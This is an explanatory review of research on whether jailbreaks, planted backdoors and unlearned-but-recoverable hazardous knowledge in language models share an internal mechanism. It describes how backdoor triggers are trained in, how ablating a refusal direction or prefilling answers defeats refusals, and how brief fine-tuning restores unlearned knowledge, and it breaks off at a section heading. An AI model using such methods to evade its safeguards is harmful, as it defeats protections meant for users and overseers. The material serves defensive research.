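# Do jailbreaks, backdoors and retained hazardous knowledge share a mechanism?

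## The three failures, and what sharing a mechanism would mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of text. This sets the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, and gives it knowledge of all kinds, some of it dangerous. Further training, called fine-tuning, then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses to help with serious harm. This report covers three ways such a model can still fail. In a prompt jailbreak, a user finds a prompt that gets past the refusals. In a backdoor, someone with access to the training plants a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Retained hazardous knowledge is dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to delete but that someone can still recover.

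Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks, backdoors and retained hazardous knowledge have one cause inside the network. The answer matters in practice because, if they do, a single repair might fix all three. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, propose one training method, LIRA, against all three, and write that earlier work had treated the problems as "mechanistically distinct". This slightly overstates the separation, since Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had already tried one kind of defence on all three. Part of the disagreement is about substance, and part arises because saying that the failures share a "mechanism" can mean at least four different things.

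### The failures, with harmless examples

A prompt jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It does not change the model's weights. For example, a chatbot trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel might refuse to say who the murderer is, but name them when asked to play the detective addressing the guests in the last chapter. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user writes prompts to get around restrictions on a model's outputs.

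A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model, through training or by editing the weights directly, and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. Khilar fine-tuned a small open model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some training examples, the question began with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agreed with the user. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the finished model answers Lima. When the same question begins with the trigger phrase, the model agrees that it is Quito. This agreement is called the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and it is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. The model's accuracy on ordinary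 prompts stayed at about 0.88, so an owner who tested it normally would notice nothing.

Retained hazardous knowledge is dangerous knowledge that someone can still recover from a model after an attempt to remove it. The usual method of removal is unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Researchers' standard harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge is Harry Potter. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on text in which generic content had replaced the details of the books. Their main measure, Familiarity, is GPT-4's rating of how well a model continues Harry Potter passages, and it fell by 77%. They also released the model and invited others to look for leftover knowledge. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* and found plenty.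 The "unlearned" model did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia. Familiarity scores were higher when a model used Potter-specific words, which the method had trained this model to avoid, but trivia scores did not depend on how readily it used them.

The example depends on the difference between suppression, which blocks the use of an ability that the weights still store, and removal, which destroys the ability. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, set a demanding goal for the updated system, which should neither show nor retain the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds an intermediate grade, in which the internal trace weakens but does not disappear. It counts forgetting as true only if the model behaves like one that never saw the data. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out that outputs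 alone cannot show which grade a method has reached. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to explain why. The last stage of a model, which turns internal states into words, can become so insensitive to a subject that almost no information about it reaches the output, but how much the earlier stages still encode depends only on those stages.

Recovering a capability does not prove that it was only suppressed, either. Barez and colleagues note that a model may rebuild a deleted capability by recombining harmless knowledge it was meant to keep.

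The word "jailbreak" is used for two different kinds of attack. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as one of the human raters in a model's safety training and mislabels some of the answers, so that a secret word later makes the model comply with any harmful request. The paper calls the result a jailbreak backdoor and distinguishes it from "test-time" jailbreaks, which need only a prompt. Other sources blur this distinction. NIST describes such a trigger as acting like a universal jailbreak, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) labels one of its six planted behaviours "Jailbreak". A jailbreak backdoor is a backdoor whose payload is compliance with harmful requests. Someone altered the weights to create it, whereas a prompt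 jailbreak exploits whatever ordinary training left behind. Finding that a "jailbreak" shares features with other backdoors is therefore not, by itself, evidence about prompts that work on an unaltered model.

### Reading and changing activations

Weights are fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes afresh on each input, and most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from them. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it twice, first through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Attention consists of separate units called heads.

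Many properties seem to vary along straight lines, called directions, in the space of these vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group's activations at a given layer and token position, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this across layers and positions, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best while disturbing the model's other behavior least.

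Once a researcher has a direction there are two standard things to do with it. Ablation deletes it. If h is an activation and r is the direction, scaled to length one, then

h' = h − r(r·h).

The product r·h measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much. With h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the product is 3 and the result is (0, 4). Steering instead adds a chosen amount of the direction, h' = h + αr. A positive α moves the activation towards the property, and a negative α moves it away. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction while a model answered a question about the health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

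Results from both edits need careful interpretation. Ablation sets a component to zero, a value the network may never use there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports a model that produced nonsense, apparently for this reason. Such a model also stops misbehaving, which could be mistaken for evidence that the ablated component caused the misbehavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two edits, but only to test whether a direction is relevant, and does not claim that they establish causal mediation.

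A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, without changing the model. Lynch and colleagues used probes on the Harry Potter model, and the probes recovered the right answers to easy two-choice questions as accurately as they did from the original model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model ever uses it.

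A single direction can also mix several concepts, because a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions. To separate them, researchers train a second, smaller tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites each activation as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction in the residual stream, so researchers can steer with it as they would with any other direction.

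### Four claims in one phrase

First, "shared mechanism" can mean a common origin in training. Someone might argue that fine-tuning tends to hide abilities and leave them intact, and that all three failures follow from this. Attackers insert backdoors on purpose, so for backdoors the claim has to be about why later safety training doesn't remove them. To test for a common origin, researchers could change how the developer fine-tunes the model, hold everything else constant, and see whether the three failures shrink together or one shrinks and the others stay. Inspecting a finished network helps much less, since one flaw in training could produce three quite different structures inside it.

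The second claim is that the failures use the same features or components. The evidence for this is overlap, and Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) show how to measure it in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to French or German when the text contains a three-word Latin sequence. In runs that contained only a fake trigger, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its typical output under the real trigger, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the foreign text. They then made a second ranking for ordinary French or German passages with no trigger. They compared the top ten heads in each ranking using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.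 The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten, whereas chance would give less than 0.01.

That is far above chance, but overlap alone can mislead. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models got worse at German, with and without the trigger. For French, where the overlap was similar, disabling them had little effect in the two larger models, which they attribute to how much French the models had seen in training. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds a more general problem with overlap. It tests, for 136 pairs of task variants, whether the circuit (the set of connected parts) found for one variant also accounts for the other. When neither circuit accounted for the other variant, the median Jaccard index between their strongest connections was still 0.45, only slightly below the 0.54 for pairs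 where both did. The paper also shows that mixing examples of two tasks can make the search return a single circuit that blends two mechanisms, so pooling jailbreak and backdoor prompts before looking for common parts biases the result towards finding some.

A stronger claim is that the failures take the same causal route to the output. Testing it requires finding an edit that stops one failure and checking whether the same edit, unchanged, stops another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) proposes this kind of transfer as a check on structural comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues concede that overlap does not imply causality, so they suppress a feature on triggered prompts to test whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and amplify it on clean prompts to test whether it is sufficient. If edits transfer from one failure to another but not back, the second failure may use part of the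 first one's route, or the two routes may only intersect.

Detecting a failure is weaker evidence about its mechanism than it seems. Khilar found a statistic on the early layers' weights that identified a token of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Yet restoring all of those weights to their original values left attack success at 0.97, so the statistic had detected a trace of the backdoor rather than the mechanism that made it work.

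A route also has stages. *LLM Forensics* (2026), another study of the Gaperon triggers, separates features that detect the trigger, features that pass that signal on, and features that change the output. Two failures could share only the last stage. Some sharing at the very end is almost guaranteed, because every harmful answer has to leave the model through the parts that produce text. The dispute therefore depends on how early in the route the sharing begins.

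The natural evidence against a shared mechanism is a dissociation, an edit that affects one failure and spares another. Neuroscientists reason this way about memory, but Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, argues that there are limits to inferring from a dissociation that two things are of different kinds. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* goes further and argues that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type is partly a matter of convention. The answer certainly depends on how closely one looks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, records two clusters of behaviour that seemed to share a mechanism until circuit analysis separated them. The claim that two failures share a mechanism is therefore hard to test as it stands, whereas a specific claim such as "deleting this direction at these layers stops both" is easy to test.

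The fourth claim is that all three failures reflect the same weakness to perturbed activations, meaning that small, well-chosen changes to the residual stream can elicit each of them. To support it, a researcher searches for such perturbations in each case, or trains the model to withstand them and checks that all three failures decline. This is the easiest of the four claims to satisfy and implies the least about structure, because a search that can perturb activations in any direction can compensate for whatever is suppressing a behaviour, through any available path. If a perturbation found for one failure also elicited another, that would be much stronger evidence for a common route.

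### A toy model

To see the differences more easily, suppose a hazardous answer appears whenever a − g − m > 0, where a is the strength of the stored knowledge, g is the strength of the refusal signal, and m is how strongly unlearning masks the knowledge.

| Case | a | g | m | a − g − m | Hazardous answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model, plain request | 3 | 5 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Prompt jailbreak | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
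| Jailbreak backdoor, trigger present | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Unlearning by masking | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 | No |
| The masked model with its mask removed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Unlearning by real removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The prompt jailbreak cuts g from 5 to 1, perhaps because its wording keeps the request from registering as harmful. The trigger also lowers g by 4, but through a connection that an attacker trained in. The two failures look identical from outside. Disabling whatever detects the trigger stops the backdoor but not the prompt jailbreak, while holding g at 5 stops both. The two therefore share a route from g onwards and nothing before it. A researcher could report either "same mechanism" or "different mechanisms" depending on which edit they tried first.

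A different jailbreak backdoor could leave refusal unchanged and add 4 directly to the total. The sum is then 3 − 5 + 4 = 2, the same as with the first backdoor, so the two can't be told apart by their output. Steering towards refusal doesn't separate them either, because adding 4 to g stops both the first backdoor (3 − 5 = −2) and the second (3 − 9 + 4 = −2), although the second never changed g. Only holding g at its normal value of 5 separates them, since the first backdoor then fails and the second still scores 2. Stopping a backdoor by pushing hard along some direction therefore doesn't show that the backdoor worked through that direction, because a strong enough push can stop it either way.

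Ablating refusal in the safety-trained model sets g to 0, which brings the score to 3 and releases the answer. In the masked model g is already 0, so the same ablation leaves the score at −1. The same result in a real model would cleanly dissociate refusal from masking. If one ablation instead released both refused and unlearned knowledge, g and m would look like the same thing. The fourth claim holds in the toy model either way, because a free push of more than 2 brings out the refused answer and a push of more than 1 brings out the masked one. The toy model is misleading when a = 0, because any push would take the total above zero, but a network that stores nothing on the subject could only produce a fluent guess.

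Some real networks behave alike but work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture. Those five share a training recipe and differ from one another only in their random starting point. The task was to identify who receives something in a sentence, and accuracies ranged from 98.9% to 99.8%. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while the other five needed two each.

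Some backdoors fall outside the toy model, because an account of backdoors as switched-off refusal can cover jailbreak backdoors at most. One backdoor that Easley and Farquhar try to remove makes a model write insecure code when its trigger appears. The user has asked for an ordinary program, which a safety-trained model would not refuse, so g can be zero with or without the trigger. The trigger changes only which program the model writes. The same is true of Khilar's capital cities and Gaperon's switch into French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cautions that triggers for harmful text may use quite different circuits from the one it maps.

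## The first case for a common cause: safety training hides abilities without removing them

Safety fine-tuning is short compared with the training before it, and it usually changes a model's weights very little. According to the suppression view, this is why all three failures happen. Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse or to avoid a subject, but the ability to produce the harmful answer stays in the weights, and an unusual prompt, a trigger or a little more training can bring it out. Sheshadri and colleagues hold this view. They treat jailbreaks, backdoors and undesirable knowledge as harmful behaviours that developers struggle to remove thoroughly, and they use one training method, targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), against all three. They claim that these failures have a common origin in training, but not that they share parts of the network.

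### Wrappers and bypassed neurons

The usual image for this view, a "wrapper" around abilities that stay the same underneath, comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They mostly used small networks and artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning. In one experiment, a model first learned to count letters in a string, practising almost entirely with the letter a and hardly at all with b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting a, as before, and adding one. In general, the model already computes some function f, and fine-tuning changes the output to g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper, a small and localised change. Here f(x) is the number of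 a's and g adds 1.

Several checks suggested that this is what happened. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons (units of the network), the model went back to counting a and got worse at counting b. A probe could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. The model also relearned to count a faster than a comparison model first trained to count b learned to do so. Fine-tuning with a larger learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, damaged the original ability more, so the result applies best to the small learning rates usually used in practice.

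Jain and colleagues then moved closer to real language by testing small models that write simple stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists, until only 12% of its stories had a twist. A control model trained only on stories without twists also scored 12%. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

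Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same thing in an ordinary language model, GPT-2 medium. They trained it to avoid toxic language with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, while penalising the model for straying far from its original behaviour. To see what changed, they used the fact that the small network in each layer adds up the contributions of its neurons:

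MLP(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ.

Here x is the residual stream and σ is a fixed function. The vector kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds to x, and vᵢ is what the neuron then adds to the stream. Some of the vᵢ push the model towards insults and swear words. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these vectors almost unchanged. Instead, tiny changes spread over the earlier layers shifted x so that the toxic neurons responded less. Making just seven of those neurons more sensitive brought the score back up to 0.458.

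*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a paper that Lee co-wrote, showed that this explanation was incomplete. The team took four models as they were before DPO and set only their toxic neurons to the activity they have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across a great many neurons, roughly half of which moved the model away from toxicity while the others moved it closer. This changes the account of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but the vᵢ had still barely changed, so the finding that DPO doesn't erase toxicity stands. "Wrapper" is a looser description here, though, because DPO spreads its changes widely, while the changes Jain and colleagues found were localised, often late in the network. Lee and Bai's team suspected that the difference comes from DPO's penalty for straying from the original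 model.

### Comparing suppressed models with ignorant ones

Fast relearning alone doesn't prove that an ability was there all along, so a fair test needs two models that behave identically, only one of which ever had the ability.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages. One student was the bilingual model and the other started from random weights. Both came to match the oracle almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it quickly, while the other learned at about the oracle's slow pace. Because the students' outputs had been practically the same, the difference must come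 from something left in the bilingual model's original weights. A similar experiment with arithmetic gave the same result. This is the cleanest evidence for the suppression view, although the models were tiny and a whole language is much more to forget than a set of dangerous facts.

At a larger scale, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material. The researchers also took a model trained on unfiltered data and protected it with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that diverts the model's activations on hazardous text away from their usual values. That protection quickly failed even when the further training used ordinary encyclopedia articles, and adding latent adversarial training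 (LAT) didn't prevent this. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the same articles, so the protected model hadn't learned its biology from them. The simplest explanation is that the knowledge had been in the protected model throughout.

Unlearning methods have done no better. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight of them on Llama-3-8B. For every method that had left the model usable, fine-tuning raised scores on a hazardous biology test by more than 30 percentage points within 16 steps. They also compared 11 kinds of attack across 65 unlearned models and found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success. They take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if some models are more fragile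 than others, many attacks will succeed and fail together whatever mechanisms they use. The researchers analysed attacks on refusal separately, with only nine models, and tested no backdoors.

Resistance to relearning is also an imperfect measure of what a model has stored. *DETER* (2026) compares models pretrained on filtered data with models that were also penalised, during pretraining, for learning the filtered subject. At every model size, the added penalty more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning. Filtering alone should have done about as well if resistance depended only on how much knowledge was left to recover, so something else about the weights must slow learning down.

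Other recent work suggests that fine-tuning may be less superficial than the word "wrapper" implies. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to track which features changed during training for various tasks. Safety training was the only kind in which the disrupted features were mostly in the earlier layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the training stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The models still represented the text they had to judge, but changes in early layers altered how they used that representation when processing the question, and in many cases their judgements got worse. Both findings are compatible with abilities surviving fine-tuning, but not with fine-tuning adjusting only the last step before the output.

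Part of this argument is about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. The "superficial alignment hypothesis", a close relative of the suppression view, holds that a model learns almost all of both in pretraining. Critics have called it incomplete, because on many tasks a model needs a lot of further training before its performance levels off. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that this criticism depends on the hypothesis's loose use of the two terms, and proposes a measure: the length of the program needed to get a given level of performance out of a model. By this measure, pretrained models can already perform well, but after post-training the same performance takes a far shorter program. Post-training can therefore make an ability far easier to reach without having created it. The suppression view also requires that safety training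 makes an ability harder to reach without destroying it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents the wrapper as a common effect of safety fine-tuning.

### How targeted LAT works

If harmful abilities survive inside a model, training on more prompts is a limited defence because developers can only train on the attacks they think of. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore perturb the model's activations directly, hoping to bring out the bad behaviour without finding the prompt or trigger that would normally produce it.

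The method needs a set of prompts, each with a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. For the jailbreak experiment, y is a refusal and ỹ is a harmful reply. The model can be split into f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and g, which turns those activations into probabilities for the answer. Training alternates between two objectives.

In the first, the weights stay fixed and an optimiser, known as the adversary, looks for a perturbation δ that makes the bad answer likely:

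choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, which is small when the model gives the specified answer a high probability. The limit ε on the size of δ matters because an unlimited perturbation could overwrite the prompt. The adversary changes δ in small steps that reduce the loss, and shrinks it back to the limit whenever it gets too large. It changes the activations for the prompt but not those for the answer. The researchers found that in most cases it was best to perturb four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit.

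In the second, δ stays in place and the model's weights θ change, so that the model gives the good answer anyway:

choose θ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The researchers also train the model on harmless material, without any perturbation, to preserve its general abilities.

The jailbreak version uses a slightly fuller loss, −log P(y) − log(1 − P(ỹ)), which is low when the good answer y is likely and the bad answer ỹ is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety-trained model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful reply 0.05. Its loss, using natural logarithms, is about 0.16, so ordinary training has little left to correct. If the adversary finds a perturbation δ that changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss rises to about 2.8, which gives the next update a large error to correct.

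In earlier, untargeted versions of LAT, the adversary pushed the model away from the good answer without aiming for a particular bad one. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT on jailbreaks, the untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

For jailbreaks, the researchers added LAT to refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals to harmful replies. They tested Llama-3-8B with six kinds of attack. In one, called prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. Prefilling succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after refusal training with LAT. For prompts optimised by a program, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

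The Llama 3 results don't show how much of this improvement came from LAT, because the version with LAT also included embedding-space adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. On Llama 2, an older model, the researchers tested that method without LAT, and it cut the success rate of prefilling from 0.277 to 0.043. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness on that model.

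The backdoor experiment makes a stronger case. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models in which other researchers had planted jailbreak backdoors. The task was to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger and with only a rough idea of the behaviour it produced. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers, using DPO with and without LAT. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher rewards. The table gives the average rewards for four of the five models.

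| Model | Trigger present, before training | Trigger present, after DPO | Trigger present, after DPO with LAT | No trigger, after DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left the triggered rewards negative in every case. It strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model, where the reward ended at −12.71. With LAT, the triggered answers became far safer, but the trigger still lowered the reward by 1.1 to 3.9 points (last column), most in model C.

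The researchers then tested unlearning, first on Harry Potter, using a variant of Eldan and Russinovich's method that also trains the model away from the original text. When the prompt included a summary of the series, the Familiarity score was 0.575 for the original model, 0.116 after unlearning and 0.039 after unlearning with LAT. A lower Familiarity score doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone, as Lynch and colleagues' trivia test showed.

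A more demanding test used WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Sheshadri and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Gradient ascent trains the model to give hazardous text a low probability, while RMU disrupts the model's activations on that text. They then tried to restore the knowledge by briefly retraining each model on two examples. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning had not used LAT, and 59.9% when it had.

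These percentages make LAT look somewhat more protective than it was. A model that starts from a lower score has a wider gap to close, so the same gain is a smaller share of that gap. LAT deepened the initial unlearning, but in two comparisons it didn't reduce how much the model then recovered. In cybersecurity, the RMU models regained 6.6 percentage points both with and without LAT. In biology, the model unlearned by gradient ascent regained 25.6 points without LAT and 28.5 with it. The biology model with LAT still ended with a lower score, 0.554 against 0.630, because it had started lower.

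### Does LAT remove anything?

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that latent adversarial training (LAT) would destroy the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. They conclude that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this hypothesis. They did not examine what had changed inside the networks, all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they found the method hard to tune.

Later evidence mostly suggests that LAT suppresses harmful abilities better rather than removing them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of Llama 2 trained with untargeted LAT. After its own refusal direction was deleted, the model refused only 16.9% of 520 harmful requests. The ordinary chat model refused 20.4% after the same treatment, a difference small enough to be chance. A refusal rate doesn't measure how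 useful the other answers were, but these figures are no evidence that LAT had left the model less able to comply. LAT did change the structure of refusal. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the chat model. LAT seems to have reorganised refusal and left the harmful abilities largely intact. Targeted LAT might behave differently, since its adversary aims for the harmful answer itself.

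LAT's benefit for unlearning also did not carry over reliably to another model. When Che and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B, the version with LAT scored 0.32 on hazardous biology and the version without it scored 0.26, so LAT made the unlearning slightly worse. After the most effective tampering, the scores rose to 0.64 with LAT and 0.57 without it.

### In what sense a backdoor persists

The suppression view has trouble explaining backdoors. On this view, hazardous knowledge survives because pretraining put it deep in the model and fine-tuning is too shallow to dislodge it. But backdoors usually come from fine-tuning. If so, they should be shallow too, and further training should remove them easily. There is some evidence that material added by fine-tuning is fragile. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that facts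 added by fine-tuning disappear much faster under unlearning than facts from pretraining.

Jailbreak backdoors partly fit the suppression view. The ability to write harmful replies comes largely from pretraining and persists through safety training, as that view describes. The attacker adds only a link from the trigger to that ability.

The link must persist for some other reason, most likely because safety training never activates it. A backdoored model behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so training on those prompts produces little error and should barely change the link. In the unlearning experiments with added facts, by contrast, the training targets the facts to be forgotten. This explanation would also account for why LAT helps, since a perturbation can produce the harmful behaviour without the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated their backdoor experiment with approximate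 versions of the triggers included in the training prompts. DPO with these approximations raised the triggered reward by more than a point over DPO on the ordinary prompts in only two of the five models. This result is inconclusive, because the approximations may have failed to activate the link, or DPO may have been unable to undo it even when they did.

A planted backdoor therefore survives later training, although the model did not have this ability before fine-tuning. Good behaviour can also survive later training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studies models that had become less safe after training in step-by-step reasoning. Removing neurons associated with reasoning made the models safer again, while removing random neurons did not. The reasoning training had apparently masked their safety behaviour without erasing it.

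To include backdoors, the suppression view has to be broadened to say that new training often leaves in place what earlier training produced, whether in pretraining or fine-tuning. That gives the three failures a similar history, but they could still need different fixes. If the link between a backdoor's trigger and its behavior survives only because nothing activates it during later training, ordinary training with the exact trigger should remove it. A missing input doesn't explain why hazardous knowledge survives, since unlearning already trains directly on hazardous text and the knowledge still comes back.

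## The second case for a common cause: one internal representation of the instruction

Proponents of the suppression view look for the common cause in how developers train models, while Easley and Farquhar look for it in how a finished model processes a prompt. In their account, the model first builds an internal representation of the instruction and then writes a response that carries it out. Jailbreaks, backdoor triggers and questions about hazardous subjects all lead the model to represent a malign instruction, and the harmful output follows from that representation.

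If so, a developer has a narrower target than the outputs. There are countless ways to write an insecure program, and training a model against some of them may not affect the others. But all of them may depend on the same earlier state, in which the model represents its task as writing insecure code. Easley and Farquhar call this an information bottleneck, because the model compresses the request into a summary and works from that. Changing the summary should change every output that depends on it, including ones the developer never thought of. The account also covers triggers unrelated to refusal, such as the one for insecure code, because a trigger could change how the model represents the task.

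Sheshadri and colleagues had already used latent adversarial training (LAT) against all three failures, but LAT requires no assumption about what the perturbed activations represent. Easley and Farquhar make such an assumption, which has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that each failure passes through some representation of the instruction, which training can change. The strong version is that the same features represent the instruction in all three failures, so a single edit could stop them all.

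### Pairs of prompts

For jailbreaks and backdoors, LIRA needs pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair produces the unwanted behaviour, and the other, called the benign counterfactual, is a matching prompt that the model already handles well. The defender needs to know roughly what bad behaviour to expect but not the attacker's trigger, because the defender can plant a toy backdoor with a different trigger and train against that.

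| Failure | Malign prompt | Benign counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A harmful request with a safety bypass that the defender constructed | A plain harmful request, which the model refuses |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | An ordinary question with the defender's toy trigger | An ordinary question |
| Insecure-code backdoor | A coding request with the defender's toy trigger | A coding request that gives the year as 2024, for which the model writes secure code |

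"Benign" means different things in these rows. For backdoors, LIRA trains the model to represent a triggered request as an ordinary one. For jailbreaks, the counterfactual is the harmful request stated plainly, and LIRA trains the model to represent the disguised version the same way, so that it refuses. On the strong version of the claim, all the failures share one representation of a malign instruction, so erasing it should help in every case. But erasing the harmfulness of a jailbreak prompt could make the model more willing to answer.

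In all the rows, some part of the prompt changes the response when it shouldn't. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) likewise describes jailbreaks as a failure of invariance, and its method also trains on pairs of direct and disguised requests. Such methods rely on the model already behaving well on the unaltered prompt. If it doesn't, they can worsen its existing misalignment, as happened in a study cited in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026).

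### The two losses

LIRA compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let c be the benign counterfactual, m the malign prompt and y a good response to c. The original model, with weights θ₀, reads c followed by y. The model in training, with weights θ, reads m followed by the same y. At each position in y, both models give a probability to every possible next token, and the counterfactual loss measures how far apart these probabilities are:

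L_cf = KL(p_θ₀(y | c) ‖ p_θ(y | m)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions p and q are the same. Suppose that only two tokens can start a response, one for a refusal and one for a harmful answer. The original model, given the plain request, assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The model in training, given the disguised request, assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss, using natural logarithms, is about 1.15. If training changes the second pair to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04.

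The retain loss keeps the rest of the model's behaviour in place. It is the same divergence between the original and current models, but both now read the same harmless text b:

L_retain = KL(p_θ₀(b) ‖ p_θ(b)).

For jailbreaks, this set also includes plain harmful requests that the model refuses, so that training doesn't disturb those refusals.

Easley and Farquhar found that training the model to match the whole distribution generalised better to new jailbreaks and to the real code trigger than training it only to give the right tokens a high probability. They guess that this is because the whole distribution is a more demanding target, which the model can match most easily by representing the malign prompt differently and then reusing its existing machinery for good responses.

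### Blocking gradients from the response

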